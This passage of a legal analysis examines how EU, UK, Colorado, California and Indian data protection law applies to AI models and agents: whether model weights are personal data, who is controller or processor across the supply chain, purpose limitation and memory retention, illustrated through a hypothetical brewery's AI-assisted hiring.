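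National law can add to these consequences. The EDPB cites an Italian provision that prohibits using data processed in breach of data protection rules.

### Data that are personal for one holder and not for another

Both regulators treated the question as one about the model. A September 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, in a case unrelated to AI, means that it also matters who holds the model.

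The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, invited the former shareholders and creditors of Spain's Banco Popular to comment on its handling of the bank. It replaced their names with random codes and passed comments to the consulting firm Deloitte. Only the SRB could link the codes back to names, according to the German privacy blog datenschutz notizen. Some people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, agreed. The SRB challenged that decision and won in the EU's General Court in 2023, and the EDPS appealed.

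The CJEU's judgment in *Case C-413/23 P* (2025) overturned the lower court's ruling. According to the legal journal eucrim, the Court of Justice made three findings. A person's opinion is personal data about that person. Coded data can remain personal data for the organisation that holds the key, even if the recipient cannot identify anyone. An organisation's duty to tell people about a recipient depends on its own position when it collects the data, not on whether the recipient can identify them. The Court also accepted that coded data are not necessarily personal data for every recipient. Chiara (2025), in *The Court of Justice Upholds a Relative Approach to EU Data Protection*, reads this as confirming that whether data are identifiable depends on who holds them. The case concerned the data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data the same way as the GDPR.

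Under the Court's approach, whether the model is personal data must be assessed separately for the developer that publishes its weights, the integrator that downloads them to build the CV filter, and the brewery that subscribes to the filter. The developer still has the training text and knows which names to look for, so the model is more likely to be personal data in its hands. The integrator has the weights and could run published attacks, but it may not know which names to look for. The brewery never holds the model and only sends in CVs and receives scores, so the contents of the weights concern it only if they show up in what it receives. The EDPB's test, which is nine months older, includes the means available to the developer "or another person". Regulators now have to work out when another person's means should count against a company that lacks them.

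The comparison with Deloitte is limited, because Deloitte received coded data while the SRB kept the key. A model that has memorised Keller's address can also produce her name, so the integrator can get both with a suitable prompt and no key. The ruling is therefore more useful to someone who receives coded data than to someone who receives a model trained on ordinary web pages. The law firm Lewis Silkin discusses it mainly as a possible way for companies to train on coded datasets outside the GDPR.

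Passing a model on does not necessarily end the supplier's responsibility. In *Scania* (2023), a case about vehicle identification numbers, the Court held that data can be personal for someone able to identify the people concerned and, indirectly, for the company that supplies the data. By that reasoning, model weights might be personal data for a website that hosts them for download but never runs them.

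### The definition the Commission proposed and the Council deleted

In November 2025 the European Commission tried to write the relative approach into the GDPR. Its data omnibus would have added three sentences, reproduced by the IAPP, to the definition of personal data. Information would not be personal for everyone merely because one organisation could identify the person. It would not be personal for an organisation that itself had no reasonably likely means of identifying the person. And it would not become personal for that organisation merely because a later recipient might have such means. The third addition fits poorly with *Scania*, and it would have helped the website that only hosts weights. The omnibus would also have let the Commission set criteria for when coded data stop being personal.

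The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the change in a joint opinion in February 2026, arguing that a definition should state what personal data are, and that listing what they are not would make the law less certain. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil rights groups, objected in *Beyond Simplification* that the same dataset would be personal data for some companies and not for others, and that the Commission had turned a ruling about particular safeguards into a general rule. EDRi's second objection is stronger, because the Court has already accepted that data can be personal for one organisation and not for another. EDRi also argued that the change would be circular, because people would have to prove that information is personal data before they had any right to see it.

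Other critics thought the existing definition too broad. *Simplification that Delivers* (2026), by the Centre for Information Policy Leadership, a privacy think tank, argues that a wide reading diverts compliance budgets from the risks that matter and recommends putting the relative approach into the law.

The member states' governments, negotiating in the Council of the EU, sided with the regulators. The Council's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (20 February 2026) dropped the new definition and the Commission's power to set criteria, and left the EDPB to issue guidelines on when somebody is identifiable. Barczentewicz's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticised this approach for giving more power to regulators whose "maximalist readings" had made reform necessary.

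The Council agreed its final negotiating position on 21 October 2026. *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* (White) reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds provisions on coding data. Negotiations with the European Parliament can begin only once the Parliament has its own position. *EU digital reform shouldn't amend personal data definition, says key lawmaker* (Tar, 2026) reports that Marina Kaljurand, who is drafting the Parliament's position, also wants to leave the definition alone. The Commission's wording is therefore unlikely to return, but the Court's ruling stands either way.

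The Council's February text of the omnibus would also allow limited processing of sensitive data, such as data on health or trade union membership, in developing and operating AI. A developer that finds such data in its dataset or model would have to remove them. If removal would take disproportionate effort, for instance because it meant re-engineering the model, the developer could leave the data in place but would have to keep them from reaching outputs or third parties. This rule assumes that a model can contain personal data, which Hamburg denies. It also allows data to remain in the weights if they are protected at the output, whereas the EDPB's anonymity test covers direct access as well. The two are compatible because a developer using the exception would still hold personal data, but with permission.

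### Why the question matters less in Colorado

Under the GDPR, information stays personal data even when it is public, but Colorado's definition excludes publicly available information, including government records. If Keller put her address on her own website and a model memorised it, she might have a claim to erasure in the EU. In Colorado, the address would not be personal data, whether it was on a web page, in a training set or in the model's weights.

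Colorado's exclusion for publicly available information doesn't cover everything on the web, though. A phone number from a leaked customer file was never lawfully public, and Keller did not publish her neighbour's post about her. A developer that trains on a broad copy of the web may therefore hold some personal data under Colorado law without being able to say which. The state's lawmakers left open whether a model's weights count as personal data when the model was trained on such data. California amended its privacy act in 2024 to provide that personal information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting it. California also excludes much publicly available information, so the amendment matters mainly for data that people did not make public.

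Colorado's definition has little effect on the brewery's hiring, because the CVs are personal data whatever the model learned from the web. The exclusion of publicly available information mostly benefits the developer, whose training data came largely from public pages.

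## Who is controller and who is processor when a model passes through many hands?

The brewery's 60 applicants sent their CVs to one company, and software from at least one other company analyzed them. An applicant who wants to see the ranking, or correct a mistake in it, has to ask the controller. Each hiring case involves two or three companies, so it isn't always obvious which one is the controller.

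### The test, one operation at a time

The GDPR assigns the roles by operation rather than by company, so the same firm can be a controller for one operation and a processor for another. *AI Meets the GDPR* recommends dividing the chain into groups of operations that serve the same overall purpose and deciding the roles within each group. For a language model, collecting web pages and training on them would form one group, and using the model to rank a brewery's job applicants would form another.

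Within a group, the controller is whoever actually decides the purposes and essential means of processing, such as whose data to use and for how long, unless a statute names the controller. For example, national law can make the tax authority the controller for calculating tax returns.

A controller doesn't have to see the data. The law firm Mayer Brown (2020) noted this point in the EDPB's draft guidelines on controllers and processors. In its report on roles in fine-tuning AI, *Ansvarsroller enligt GDPR vid finjustering av AI-applikationer* (2026), Sweden's privacy regulator, IMY, likewise holds that access alone does not decide who is a controller. A brewery that never opened the folder of low-scoring applicants would still be the controller for their scores.

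A processor must be a separate organisation that follows the controller's documented instructions. Some suppliers are neither controller nor processor. According to IMY, this is normally true of a company that only sells or installs a server, or that only distributes AI applications without handling its customers' data. If the server company also moves the customer's databases onto the new server, it may be a processor for that job.

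Ready-made services fit poorly with the idea that a processor follows the controller's instructions. Hunton's *EDPB publishes guidelines on the concepts of controller and processor* summarises the 2020 draft as allowing a processor to offer a predefined service if the controller actively approved how the processing worked and could request changes. According to Elvinger Hoss' *EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, a weak bargaining position did not excuse a controller for accepting terms that break the GDPR.

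Both academics and industry asked the EDPB to be clearer. McAuley, Edwards and colleagues (2020), in *Comments on EDPB Guidelines 07/2020*, asked it to explain what influence technology providers have when power is plainly unequal. DIGITALEUROPE, an industry association, asked for a sharper line between essential and non-essential means in its *Response to EDPB consultation on draft Guidelines*. Regulators still draw that line differently. The English version of the CNIL's guidance counts hardware, software and their security among the essential means, while the EDPB and IMY leave much of that to the processor. Under the CNIL's wording, an integrator that picks the model behind a CV filter has decided on an essential means.

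### Joint control, from a fan page to a false advert

Organisations that determine purposes and means together are joint controllers, and they must agree who performs which duties. The EDPB recognises joint control where the parties take a common decision, or where their separate decisions "converge", meaning that the decisions complement each other and the processing could not happen without both.

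The EU's Court of Justice developed the idea of joint responsibility in cases about websites. In *Wirtschaftsakademie* (2018), a German training company ran a fan page on Facebook. Facebook placed cookies on visitors' computers, used the data to improve its advertising and gave the company statistics about its audience. The Court held the company jointly responsible, even though it was using somebody else's platform, because creating the page had given Facebook the opportunity to place the cookies.

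*Fashion ID* (2019) limited how far joint control extends. An online clothes shop had put Facebook's "Like" button on its site, and the button sent each visitor's IP address and browser details to Facebook. The Court held that the shop and Facebook jointly controlled the collection and sending of the data, since Facebook could use the data commercially and the shop gained publicity. The shop was not responsible for what Facebook did with the data afterwards. *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains* (Cobbe, Veale and Singh, 2023) interprets the ruling to mean that a controller is not normally responsible for the parts of a chain before or after those it influences.

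The Court went further in December 2025. On a Romanian marketplace owned by Russmedia, an unidentified person had posted an advert that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services, with her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her complaint, but other sites had already copied it. According to the CJEU's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-492/23* (2025), the marketplace is a controller for personal data in its users' adverts. Before publication it must identify adverts that contain sensitive data and check that the advertiser is the person described or has that person's explicit consent, unless another exception applies.

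Woods (2025), in *Image Rights and False Claims, Data Protection and Intermediary Immunity*, sets out the Court's reasoning on Russmedia. Anyone who influences the processing for their own purposes, and so helps determine its purposes and means, may be a controller, even if the parties decided nothing jointly. The Court pointed to Russmedia's terms of use, which let the company distribute, modify and reproduce users' posts and pass them to partners. It also noted that Russmedia allowed anonymous adverts and set the parameters for how adverts spread.

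Woods finds it unclear how many of these features a service must have before its operator becomes a controller, and whether narrower terms would prevent that. The same uncertainty applies to AI developers. A developer resembles Russmedia on that point if its terms let it reuse what customers type, but not if its business contract forbids reuse. The analogy is incomplete either way, because Russmedia made the data public, whereas a chat assistant returns its answer to the person who asked.

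### What regulators say about each step

The CNIL, IMY and the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) have each applied the test to AI. The ICO gives its provisional views in a consultation paper, *Generative AI fifth call for evidence*. IMY's report came out of a three-month pilot with Eggsplain, a Swedish company that supplies servers and an app store of AI applications built on other firms' models.

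There is little disagreement about who the controller is during training. The CNIL treats a company that trains a chat assistant's model on public web data as the controller because the company decides the purpose (offering an assistant) and selects the data. The ICO reaches the same result. A website that published the data is a separate controller for publishing them and is not, in principle, responsible for their reuse. A developer is still the controller if it pays a contractor to assemble the dataset under sufficiently detailed written instructions. *AI Meets the GDPR* suggests that if another firm supplies the data in return for using the finished model, that firm and the developer could be joint controllers.

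The UK and Swedish regulators diverge on some of the later steps.

| Step | United Kingdom | Sweden |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier fine-tunes a model for its own product | Supplier is controller | Supplier is normally controller |
| Supplier fine-tunes a model for one customer | Customer is controller and supplier is processor, or both are joint controllers | Customer is normally controller and supplier is processor |
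| Model answers the customer's prompts on the supplier's servers | Same two options, with joint control often likelier | Customer is normally controller and supplier may be processor |
| Supplier reuses customer data to improve its own products | Supplier is a separate controller and needs an arrangement with the customer | Supplier is normally controller |

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller, more specialised dataset. Suppose an integrator fine-tuned a model on the brewery's past recruitment files. For IMY, the brewery would normally be the controller if it set the aim, supplied the files and said what to measure the result against, even if the integrator chose the tools and technical settings. The ICO also asks whether the brewery meaningfully influenced the main decisions during fine-tuning. If it did not, the ICO would treat the two as joint controllers,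 because their purposes and means are inseparable in the outcome. The integrator could therefore be a processor under IMY's approach and a joint controller under the ICO's. The two approaches may differ less than this suggests, since a customer that only hands over its files might not fit IMY's description either.

When the model answers prompts, IMY starts from the position that the customer is the controller, because the customer decides what to use the application for, which data to give it and what to do with the results. *AI Meets the GDPR* takes the same position in its example of a bank that uses another company's model to predict loan defaults. It treats the bank as the sole controller for its clients' data, even if the developer keeps some influence over how the algorithm works, and the developer as at most a processor.

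The ICO accepts that the customer often sets the purpose, as when a law firm has a language model summarise documents, but it questions whether the customer also decides the means. The developer chose the training data and the model's design, which shape the model's accuracy and biases before any customer uses it. A customer that can neither understand nor change those choices has limited control over how the processing works. The ICO tells such a customer to get enough information from the developer to make informed decisions, or to recognise that the developer may be a controller or joint controller for part of the processing.

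The regulators also agree on suppliers' reuse of customer data for their own purposes. IMY gives the example of a supplier that analyses its customers' support requests to improve its own helpdesk. The supplier decided on the analysis, so it is normally the controller. The ICO adds that a supplier acting as a processor cannot train its general model on a customer's data unless the customer agrees to transfer the data to the supplier as a separate controller. Yet AI suppliers typically call themselves processors in their service agreements even for such reuse, according to Cobbe and colleagues. *Who is responsible for personal data when an AI model is fine-tuned?* (2026), a commentary by the Swedish law firm Fylgia, warns that a standard agreement naming the supplier as processor for everything may not be enough.

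California lets suppliers reuse client data more freely than Europe does. Under its privacy act, a "service provider" handles personal information for a business under a written contract that forbids it to sell the information or, with some exceptions, to use it for purposes not stated in the contract. A supplier without a compliant contract is not a service provider, so the contract matters more than in Europe. The state's regulations let a service provider use a client's data internally to build or improve the services it gives that client, even if the contract doesn't mention this, provided it does not use the data to perform services for somebody else. In one of the regulations' examples, an email marketing company may study how recipients react to a client's messages and offer the improved service to everyone, but it may not use that client's mailing list for another client.

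By analogy, if an integrator learned from the brewery's hiring results that its pass mark was too high, it could probably correct the mark for all customers and remain a service provider, but under the GDPR it would become a controller for that analysis. It is less clear how the California rule applies to training a shared model on the CVs themselves, because the model might later reproduce an applicant's details for a different client.

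### Who answers to the applicants?

In the case of the pasted CVs, the brewery chose the purpose, the people and the data. The developer is a processor under the contract and would remain one under IMY's reasoning. But the standard for ranking the applicants came largely from the model's training.

The usual list of essential means covers most of the important decisions about a stored record, but not the standard used to judge people. A company can therefore supply most of the standard by which an employer ranks its applicants and still look like a processor. A regulator could extend the list, since the GDPR itself refers only to "means".

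The developer also has a good argument that it is not a joint controller. It did not know about the vacancy, had no interest in who got the job, and prohibited the ranking in its acceptable use policy. It earned the same subscription fee whether or not the manager ranked applicants. In the fan-page and "Like"-button cases, Facebook collected visitors' data for its own commercial purposes, whereas the brewery's contract bars the developer from training on the CVs. The developer's marketing to HR departments suggests that it expected such use, which weakens its appeal to the policy but does not show that it decided on that use.

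An employer can define the purpose more narrowly than the brewery did. *Notat vedrørende AI-modellers anonymitet*, a memo from Denmark's state IT agency, Statens It, describes an impact assessment for public bodies that use Microsoft 365 Copilot, and treats those bodies as the controllers. One use the assessment covers is general internal assistance, such as summarising a report or drafting a speech, which excludes tasks directed at employees in personnel cases. If the brewery had a similar rule for recruitment, the manager would have broken it. The brewery would probably still be the controller, because the manager was filling its vacancy.

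The same reasoning applies if the manager uses a free personal account. The ranking serves the brewery, so the brewery is responsible for it, and the GDPR's exemption for purely personal activities does not cover the manager. A manager who copied the CVs for a private project would be a controller for that project. The developer's position does change, because the brewery has given it no instructions and has no contract with it. If the developer keeps the text for training, it does so for its own purposes and is a controller for that use.

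The brewery has then passed 60 CVs to an outside company without the processor contract that the GDPR requires, and probably without telling the applicants. It must still answer an applicant who asks for a copy of the ranking, although the only copy is in an account it cannot open. A ban on private accounts would help the brewery show that it had taken precautions, but the brewery would still be the controller.

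In the screening-product case, the brewery's HR staff enter the job requirements and can change the pass mark of 60. This points to the brewery as controller and the integrator as processor, as their contract states. However, the integrator wrote the model's fixed instructions, which the brewery has never seen. Under the EDPB's draft condition for ready-made services, the controller must give active approval, which is hard to do for instructions it cannot read. On the ICO's approach, the integrator would be a strong candidate for joint control, stronger than the model developer, because it built the product specifically to sort applicants.

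The integrator also keeps scores and hiring outcomes to improve the filter. For that operation it is a controller under both the UK and the Swedish view, so the contract's label is wrong. The brewery hands over the outcomes and may benefit from a better filter. By analogy with *Fashion ID*, a court could find it jointly responsible for passing on the data, though not for what the integrator does with them later.

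### When the agent chooses the next step

A hiring agent adds operations that nobody listed beforehand. Freshfields' *Autonomous AI agents and the GDPR* gives the example of a prompt to reschedule client meetings, which can set off calendar searches, queries across several systems and outgoing messages without a human making a decision at any step. The brewery's one-line instruction to find a warehouse supervisor had the same effect.

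Spanish and UK regulators do not treat the agent itself as responsible. Under the Spanish regulator AEPD's February 2026 guide, *Agentic artificial intelligence*, the law attributes an agent's operations to the organisation that deploys it and determines its purposes and essential means, according to Inside Privacy's *Spanish supervisory authority issues detailed guidance on agentic AI and GDPR compliance*. The UK regulator takes the same position in its 2026 report on agents. Burges Salmon's *ICO tech futures report* notes that these systems have no legal personality, so the organisations behind them remain responsible.

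The AEPD also classifies the outside services an agent uses, according to Linklaters' *Agentic AI and data protection guidance from the Spanish AEPD*. A service that supplies only non-personal data and cannot identify any user is outside data protection law. A service that processes personal data to make the agent work is typically a processor, and an external register may be a separate controller that passes data to another controller. If the brewery's agent checked public holidays before booking interviews, the holiday calendar would probably be neither controller nor processor. The service that sends its emails would be a processor. The professional networking site would be a separate controller, and the brewery would become the controller for whatever the agent copied from it.

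That last step is awkward because only a controller may choose whose data to process, and nobody had chosen the people the agent found there. Under the Spanish rule, the brewery is still the controller because it deployed the agent and set its goal. The brewery also connected the agent to its mailbox and files, and the ICO says that choices about the data and tools an agent can reach affect how the law applies. The ICO also lists overly broad purposes among the new risks of agents.

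The integrator's role is less certain. Badin reports in *AEPD publishes guidance on agentic artificial intelligence from a data protection perspective* that roles need specific analysis when the agent is itself another company's service, as it is here. If the integrator had switched on the networking search by default and the brewery never noticed the setting, the integrator would have largely decided whose data the agent collected. A regulator could then treat the integrator as a joint controller for the search but a processor for the interview calendar.

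### Is joint control enough?

Many lawyers would say that the existing test can handle all of this. It assigns roles according to the facts of each processing operation, and parties that share influence can be joint controllers. Greenberg Traurig's *CJEU's Russmedia Decision Expands Platform Controller Duties Under GDPR* finds that the ruling consistently applies a broad, functional concept and introduces no fundamentally new principles. The fan-page case is a helpful precedent for employers and developers because the Court could hold both the training company and Facebook responsible, even though the company had no say in how Facebook's cookies worked. The ICO also presents joint control as a way to close gaps in accountability.

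Cobbe and colleagues welcome the idea that a chain can have several controllers but doubt that the roles fit AI services. A processor is supposed to be subordinate to the controller, but an AI supplier typically offers non-negotiable standard terms, runs the system on its own infrastructure, may change or withdraw it at will, and largely determines what the customer's product can do. The customer may be a small firm with no expertise in AI and no access to the model. Calling the supplier a processor implies that it takes instructions from the customer, when in practice the customer accepts instructions from the supplier. A court could look past the label, but someone first has to bring a case or persuade a regulator to investigate.

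Their other objection is to joint control itself, because joint controllers must divide their duties by agreement, and companies in a long chain may not know of one another. They describe an "accountability horizon" beyond which a company cannot see who supplies its suppliers or who uses its customers' products. In the screening-product case, the brewery and the model developer have no contract with each other, so any agreement between them would have to go through the integrator.

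The criticism of suppliers' contracts is strong, but it is mostly about enforcement, because false labels already carry no weight under the legal test. The objection to joint control is more fundamental, and widening the concept would make the problem worse. *AI Meets the GDPR* observes that the Court now seems to extend joint control to anyone who helped make the processing possible, and warns that everyone in an AI chain might then qualify. In that case, a developer with a million business customers would be jointly responsible for rankings, letters and meeting notes it never sees.

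Much of the disagreement is about whether shaping how a model judges people counts as determining the means of judging a particular person. IMY's reasoning suggests it does not, while the ICO thinks it often may. None of the Court's three rulings involved a model whose developer kept no data and had no aim of its own in the customer's use of it.

The answer would matter most to an applicant who suspects they were ranked lower because of a year lost to illness. If the developer and the brewery were joint controllers, the applicant could exercise their GDPR rights against either. The developer might be unable to find this applicant's CV among its customers' chats, but unlike the brewery, it could test whether the model ranks people lower for gaps in their careers.

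## Can data be collected for a specified purpose when the model has none?

Under the purpose limitation rule in Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, a controller must know why it wants personal data before it collects them. The brewery can easily state a purpose, because it wants the CVs to hire a warehouse supervisor. The developer copied the news page about Anna Keller to train a model that other companies would later use for purposes they had not yet thought of.

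### How specific a purpose must be

Under the CNIL's guidance on AI training data, a purpose is specified if the controller defines it at the start of the project, explicit if people can know and understand it, and legitimate if it fits the organisation's tasks. In its *Generative AI second call for evidence*, a February 2024 consultation paper, the UK's ICO ties legitimacy more closely to the law by requiring the controller to have a lawful basis and not to breach other rules, such as those on contracts or intellectual property. As a rough measure, the ICO says the purpose should be detailed enough for the developer, the people in the training data, the people whose data go into the finished product and the regulator to understand why and how the developer uses the data.

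A controller's purpose limits which data it may hold, and a broader purpose excludes less. An employer running payroll doesn't need data about people's hobbies, but a developer building a model to write about any subject can use that data and nearly everything else people have put online. The ICO warns that a developer whose stated purpose is merely to develop a generative model will struggle to show why it needs particular types of data, or that its interests outweigh those of the people concerned.

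This problem does not arise for many AI systems. If a developer builds a system for one known use, the CNIL treats the purpose of that use as the purpose of the development too. Its example is an organisation that collects photographs of trains with passengers on board to train software that measures how crowded the trains are. An integrator that trained a small model from scratch solely to score job applications would be in the same position.

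### The test for reuse

Under Article 6(4), a controller that wants to use data for a new purpose must check whether that purpose is compatible with the original one, unless the person consents or a law provides for the new use. The article lists five factors for this check, which can be illustrated by the integrator's plan to keep the brewery's scores and hiring outcomes and use them to improve its CV filter.

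The controller has to consider any link between the two purposes. They are linked here because both concern recruitment, although the brewery wanted to fill one job and the integrator wants a better product for all its customers. The context of collection counts against the integrator, because the applicants sent their CVs to a brewery and most have never heard of the integrator. The nature of the data also counts against it, because a few of the CVs mention illness or a trade union post, information that the GDPR protects more strictly.

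The possible consequences are mixed. A better filter may treat later applicants more fairly, but someone the brewery rejected could apply elsewhere and be screened by a filter that has learned from that rejection. Finally, the controller considers safeguards, such as replacing names with codes. With that safeguard, the integrator could probably justify using past scores to correct its pass mark, but it would have a much weaker case for training a model on the full CVs. However, the integrator makes this assessment itself, and a regulator may never review it.

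This test is as hard to apply to training a general-purpose model as the requirement to specify a purpose. The ICO applies the test when a developer trains a second model on data it gathered for the first, and treats people's reasonable expectations when the data was collected as a key factor. Keller had no dealings with the developer and probably no expectations about it. The link between the purposes is easy to show, since almost anything is related to "generating text". The consequences are unknown because they depend on products that other companies have yet to build.

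The assessment therefore depends mostly on safeguards. For developers with no direct relationship to the people concerned, the ICO suggests public information campaigns, prominent privacy notices, and anonymisation or other privacy-enhancing technologies.

### What the CNIL and the ICO would forbid

The CNIL requires a stated purpose to include the type of system and its foreseeable capabilities. One wording it approves describes a large language model that can answer questions, write letters, reports and code, translate, summarise, and classify text. It rejects "development of a generative AI model" because no capabilities are mentioned. It also rejects the development of a model to identify a person's age, because the type of model is missing.

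Scoring CVs is text classification, so the approved wording already covers the model inside the integrator's filter. The CNIL's rule would not stop the developer from training the model or selling the integrator access to it, but it would forbid a purpose stated in one vague line. If a developer had collected street photographs for a vehicle detector, the rule would also make it hard to train a face recogniser on them, because the face recogniser would not match the stated type or capabilities.

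The CNIL also expects the developer to remind customers that they must define their own purposes as precisely as possible. As non-binding good practice, it recommends naming the foreseeable capabilities that carry the most risk, such as those the AI Act treats as high-risk, which include recruitment. A developer that followed this advice would at least tell people that a model trained on their words might rank job applicants.

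The ICO treats gathering web data, developing a model and developing an application on that model as separate purposes, even if one company does all three. In the screening-product case, the integrator must state what the filter is for and which data it needs, which is easy because the product does one job. The ICO's approach therefore allows the filter too.

Requiring a separate purpose for each stage would prohibit a company from moving from one stage to the next without saying so. If the model developer launched its own CV filter, it could not rely on the purpose it had given for training the model. If it wanted to fine-tune the filter on CVs that users had pasted into free accounts, it would have to assess whether that reuse was compatible with the purpose for which it had collected them.

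The ICO's *Purpose limitation in the generative AI lifecycle* summarises consultation responses that broadly supported separating the stages of the lifecycle but showed little agreement about training. Developers and law firms said that it is hard to state an explicit purpose during development because a model's uses are open-ended. Some civil society groups said it was impossible, which would mean that nobody could lawfully train such a model on personal data. Technology trade bodies objected that development and use form a cycle, for instance when a model keeps learning after its release. Respondents of all kinds asked for examples of a sufficiently specific training purpose. The ICO kept its position and said it would consider examples for later guidance, whereas the CNIL has already published some.

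The case for accepting a broad purpose if the developer adds safeguards depends on where harm is likely to occur. Training on the news page does Keller little harm unless the model later reveals her address, and removing personal details before training reduces that risk. The applicants can lose a job only when an employer uses the model on them, and by then there is a controller with a definite purpose. Many of the ICO's respondents made the related point that separating the stages lets organisations match their checks to each stage's risks.

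This argument is convincing for the 60 applicants but less so for Keller. Purpose limitation is meant to let her foresee what will happen to her data, but a list of capabilities describes only what the model can do. She can object to the training, but only if she finds out about it.

### A purpose that binds the model

The philosopher Mühlhoff and the legal scholar Ruschemeier propose the opposite solution in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, a January 2024 preprint. They argue that a model should have its own purpose that binds everyone who later uses it.

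They imagine a hospital research group that trains a model to predict depression or anxiety from recordings of patients' voices. The patients volunteered their data to improve psychiatric treatment. The group anonymises the data and the model, then sells the model to an insurer, which runs it on people who call its hotline. The GDPR applies when the insurer analyses a caller, but not to the sale, because an anonymous model falls outside it. The EDPB's 2024 opinion on AI models has the same consequence. Anonymising the model therefore removes the GDPR's limit on selling it for a new purpose. The people at risk are the callers, who were never in the training data and may have to consent to the analysis if they want insurance.

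Under the proposed rule, a company could train, use or transfer a model only for the purposes the training data was collected for. A company that trained on another organisation's dataset would have to find out why the data was collected and keep to that purpose, even if the data was now anonymous. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier argue that people will stop volunteering data for research if the results can be used for any purpose. They also argue that a model able to predict illness from a voice gives its owner power over anyone whose voice the owner can record, even before the owner uses it. Individual rights offer little protection against this power, since a job applicant who refuses to have their voice analysed may no longer be considered.

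They find the GDPR's compatibility test inadequate because controllers apply it themselves and can avoid it by obtaining consent. They also reject the AI Act's "intended purpose" as a substitute, because the provider chooses it and need not match it to the reason for collecting the data.

Taken literally, the rule would make general-purpose models unlawful. People wrote the pages in a web dataset for many reasons, and hardly any of them wrote to help software screen job applications. Some financial firms raised a milder form of this objection with the ICO. They feared that fixing purposes during development would limit their choice of uses and prevent beneficial ones.

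Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier do not seem to want a ban, because their enforcement scheme assumes that such models exist. Anyone training a model would first assess how others might use it, including in unintended ways. If the assessment found high-risk uses, the developer would have to register the model in a public database. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier expect exceptionally large models to be registered. An authority would decide whether the developer could publish a registered model's weights or had to offer access through its own servers, where the developer can control who uses the model and for what.

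It is unclear what purpose a developer would register for a general-purpose model. If "general assistance" were enough, the rule would forbid very little. If the developer had to list the permitted uses, the list would resemble the CNIL's list of capabilities, except that it would also bind customers.

A binding list of purposes could change the pasted-CVs case. The developer's acceptable use policy forbids assessing job applicants, so the manager who ranks them breaks a contract. If the model's registered purposes excluded recruitment, the ranking would be unlawful regardless of the contract. But the developer could also put recruitment on the list, and the applicants would have no say. The proposal is much stronger for narrow models trained on data that people gave for a particular cause, such as the voice recordings. There it would close a gap in the GDPR.

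### Agents that remember

The purpose also determines when the controller must delete the data, which is a problem for AI agents with long-term memory. *FORGETMENOT* (2026), an audit of commercial agents, covers both memory that stores facts about the user in a separate module and memory that retrieves information from earlier conversations. The agent may store information automatically or when the user asks it to.

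Suppose the brewery's hiring agent has such a memory. An applicant asks to move an interview because of a hospital appointment, and the agent stores the reason. The brewery hires somebody else in March and then has little reason to keep this information. In the autumn the HR director tells the agent to find a driver, the same person applies, and the stored note affects how the agent describes them. Nobody decided to reuse health data for a second vacancy or set a date for deleting the note.

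According to *FSFM* (2026), developers have mostly focused on storing and retrieving memories, often as if an agent should keep everything indefinitely. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) warns that as a memory grows, data collection becomes less closely tied to the defined purpose. An agent can also record things nobody told it. For example, if a user turns down its suggestion to go for a run, it may infer something about the user's health.

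India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 requires an organisation to erase personal data once it is reasonable to assume that the specified purpose is no longer being served, unless another law requires the organisation to keep the data. This works when a brewery collects applications for a vacancy, because the purpose ends when the brewery fills the job. If a general assistant's purpose is to help its user, that purpose may not end until the user closes the account.

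*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a book centred on Indian law, treats "remembered" as a separate state of information, alongside states such as "collected" and "inferred". It argues that each state raises its own questions about legal basis and retention, and that traditional data governance deals only with the collected state. By that reasoning, the agent's note about the hospital appointment needs its own purpose and end date, rather than simply inheriting those of the email it came from.

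*What should AI forget?* (2026) identifies a similar gap in the GDPR. Its principles of data minimisation and erasure give good reasons to limit what an assistant keeps, but they do not specify how the assistant may turn a conversation into lasting context.

Deletion is also technically harder than it looks, because the agent may already have written summaries based on a chat or memory entry by the time a user deletes it. *Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a system that encrypts an agent's memories, so that destroying the right keys makes a message and everything derived from it unreadable, even in backups. However, unrelated information in the same summaries is lost too. If users ask the system to forget a share *p* of their messages, a memory written from *f* messages survives with probability of about (1 − *p*)<sup>*f*</sup>. If *p* is 1%, a memory based on four messages survives about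 96% of the time, and one based on 300 messages only about 5% of the time.

The practical advice is to build each memory from few sources. The brewery could apply the same idea by giving the agent a separate memory for each vacancy and erasing it after the hire, once the brewery no longer needs the records to defend itself against a complaint. Purpose limitation can therefore work for a hiring agent whose memory is set up this way. It is much harder to apply to a personal assistant that stores information about a user's work, health and family together.

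### Reuse under the data omnibus

Under Article 5(1)(b) of the GDPR, reusing data for scientific research already does not count as incompatible with the original purpose, provided the controller applies certain safeguards. The European Commission's data omnibus of November 2025 would have gone further and, as EDRi explains, treated reuse for research as compatible independently of the Article 6(4) test.

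How much the amendment would change is disputed. EDRi argues that controllers must still assess compatibility today where relevant, and that the amendment would remove an important check. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier read the current law as already presuming that research is compatible. The February 2026 draft from the Council of the EU also treated the point as a reminder of existing law, and stated that no compatibility check should be necessary.

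The effect depends heavily on what counts as research. The Commission's proposed definition, quoted in full in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* (Wyber, 2026), includes technological development and work that applies "existing knowledge in novel ways". The research must aim to add to society's general knowledge and wellbeing, but it may also serve a commercial interest.

At present the CNIL expects private research without public funding to meet all five of these criteria: novelty, creativity, uncertainty about the outcome, a systematic method, and results that others can reproduce or transfer. An integrator that improved its CV filter and kept the results secret would probably fail that test. It would have a better argument under the Commission's wording, but it would still have to show that it aimed to add to society's knowledge and not just improve its own product.

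The Council's first draft removed the definition, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. According to a note from the Council of the EU, its presidency later proposed a new, principle-based definition because several governments had asked for one. In November 2026, Science Europe's *Position Statement on the Digital Omnibus* welcomed the progress in the Council's final position. The association, which represents research funders and organisations, still wants a definition based on research methods, not on research's expected contribution to innovation.

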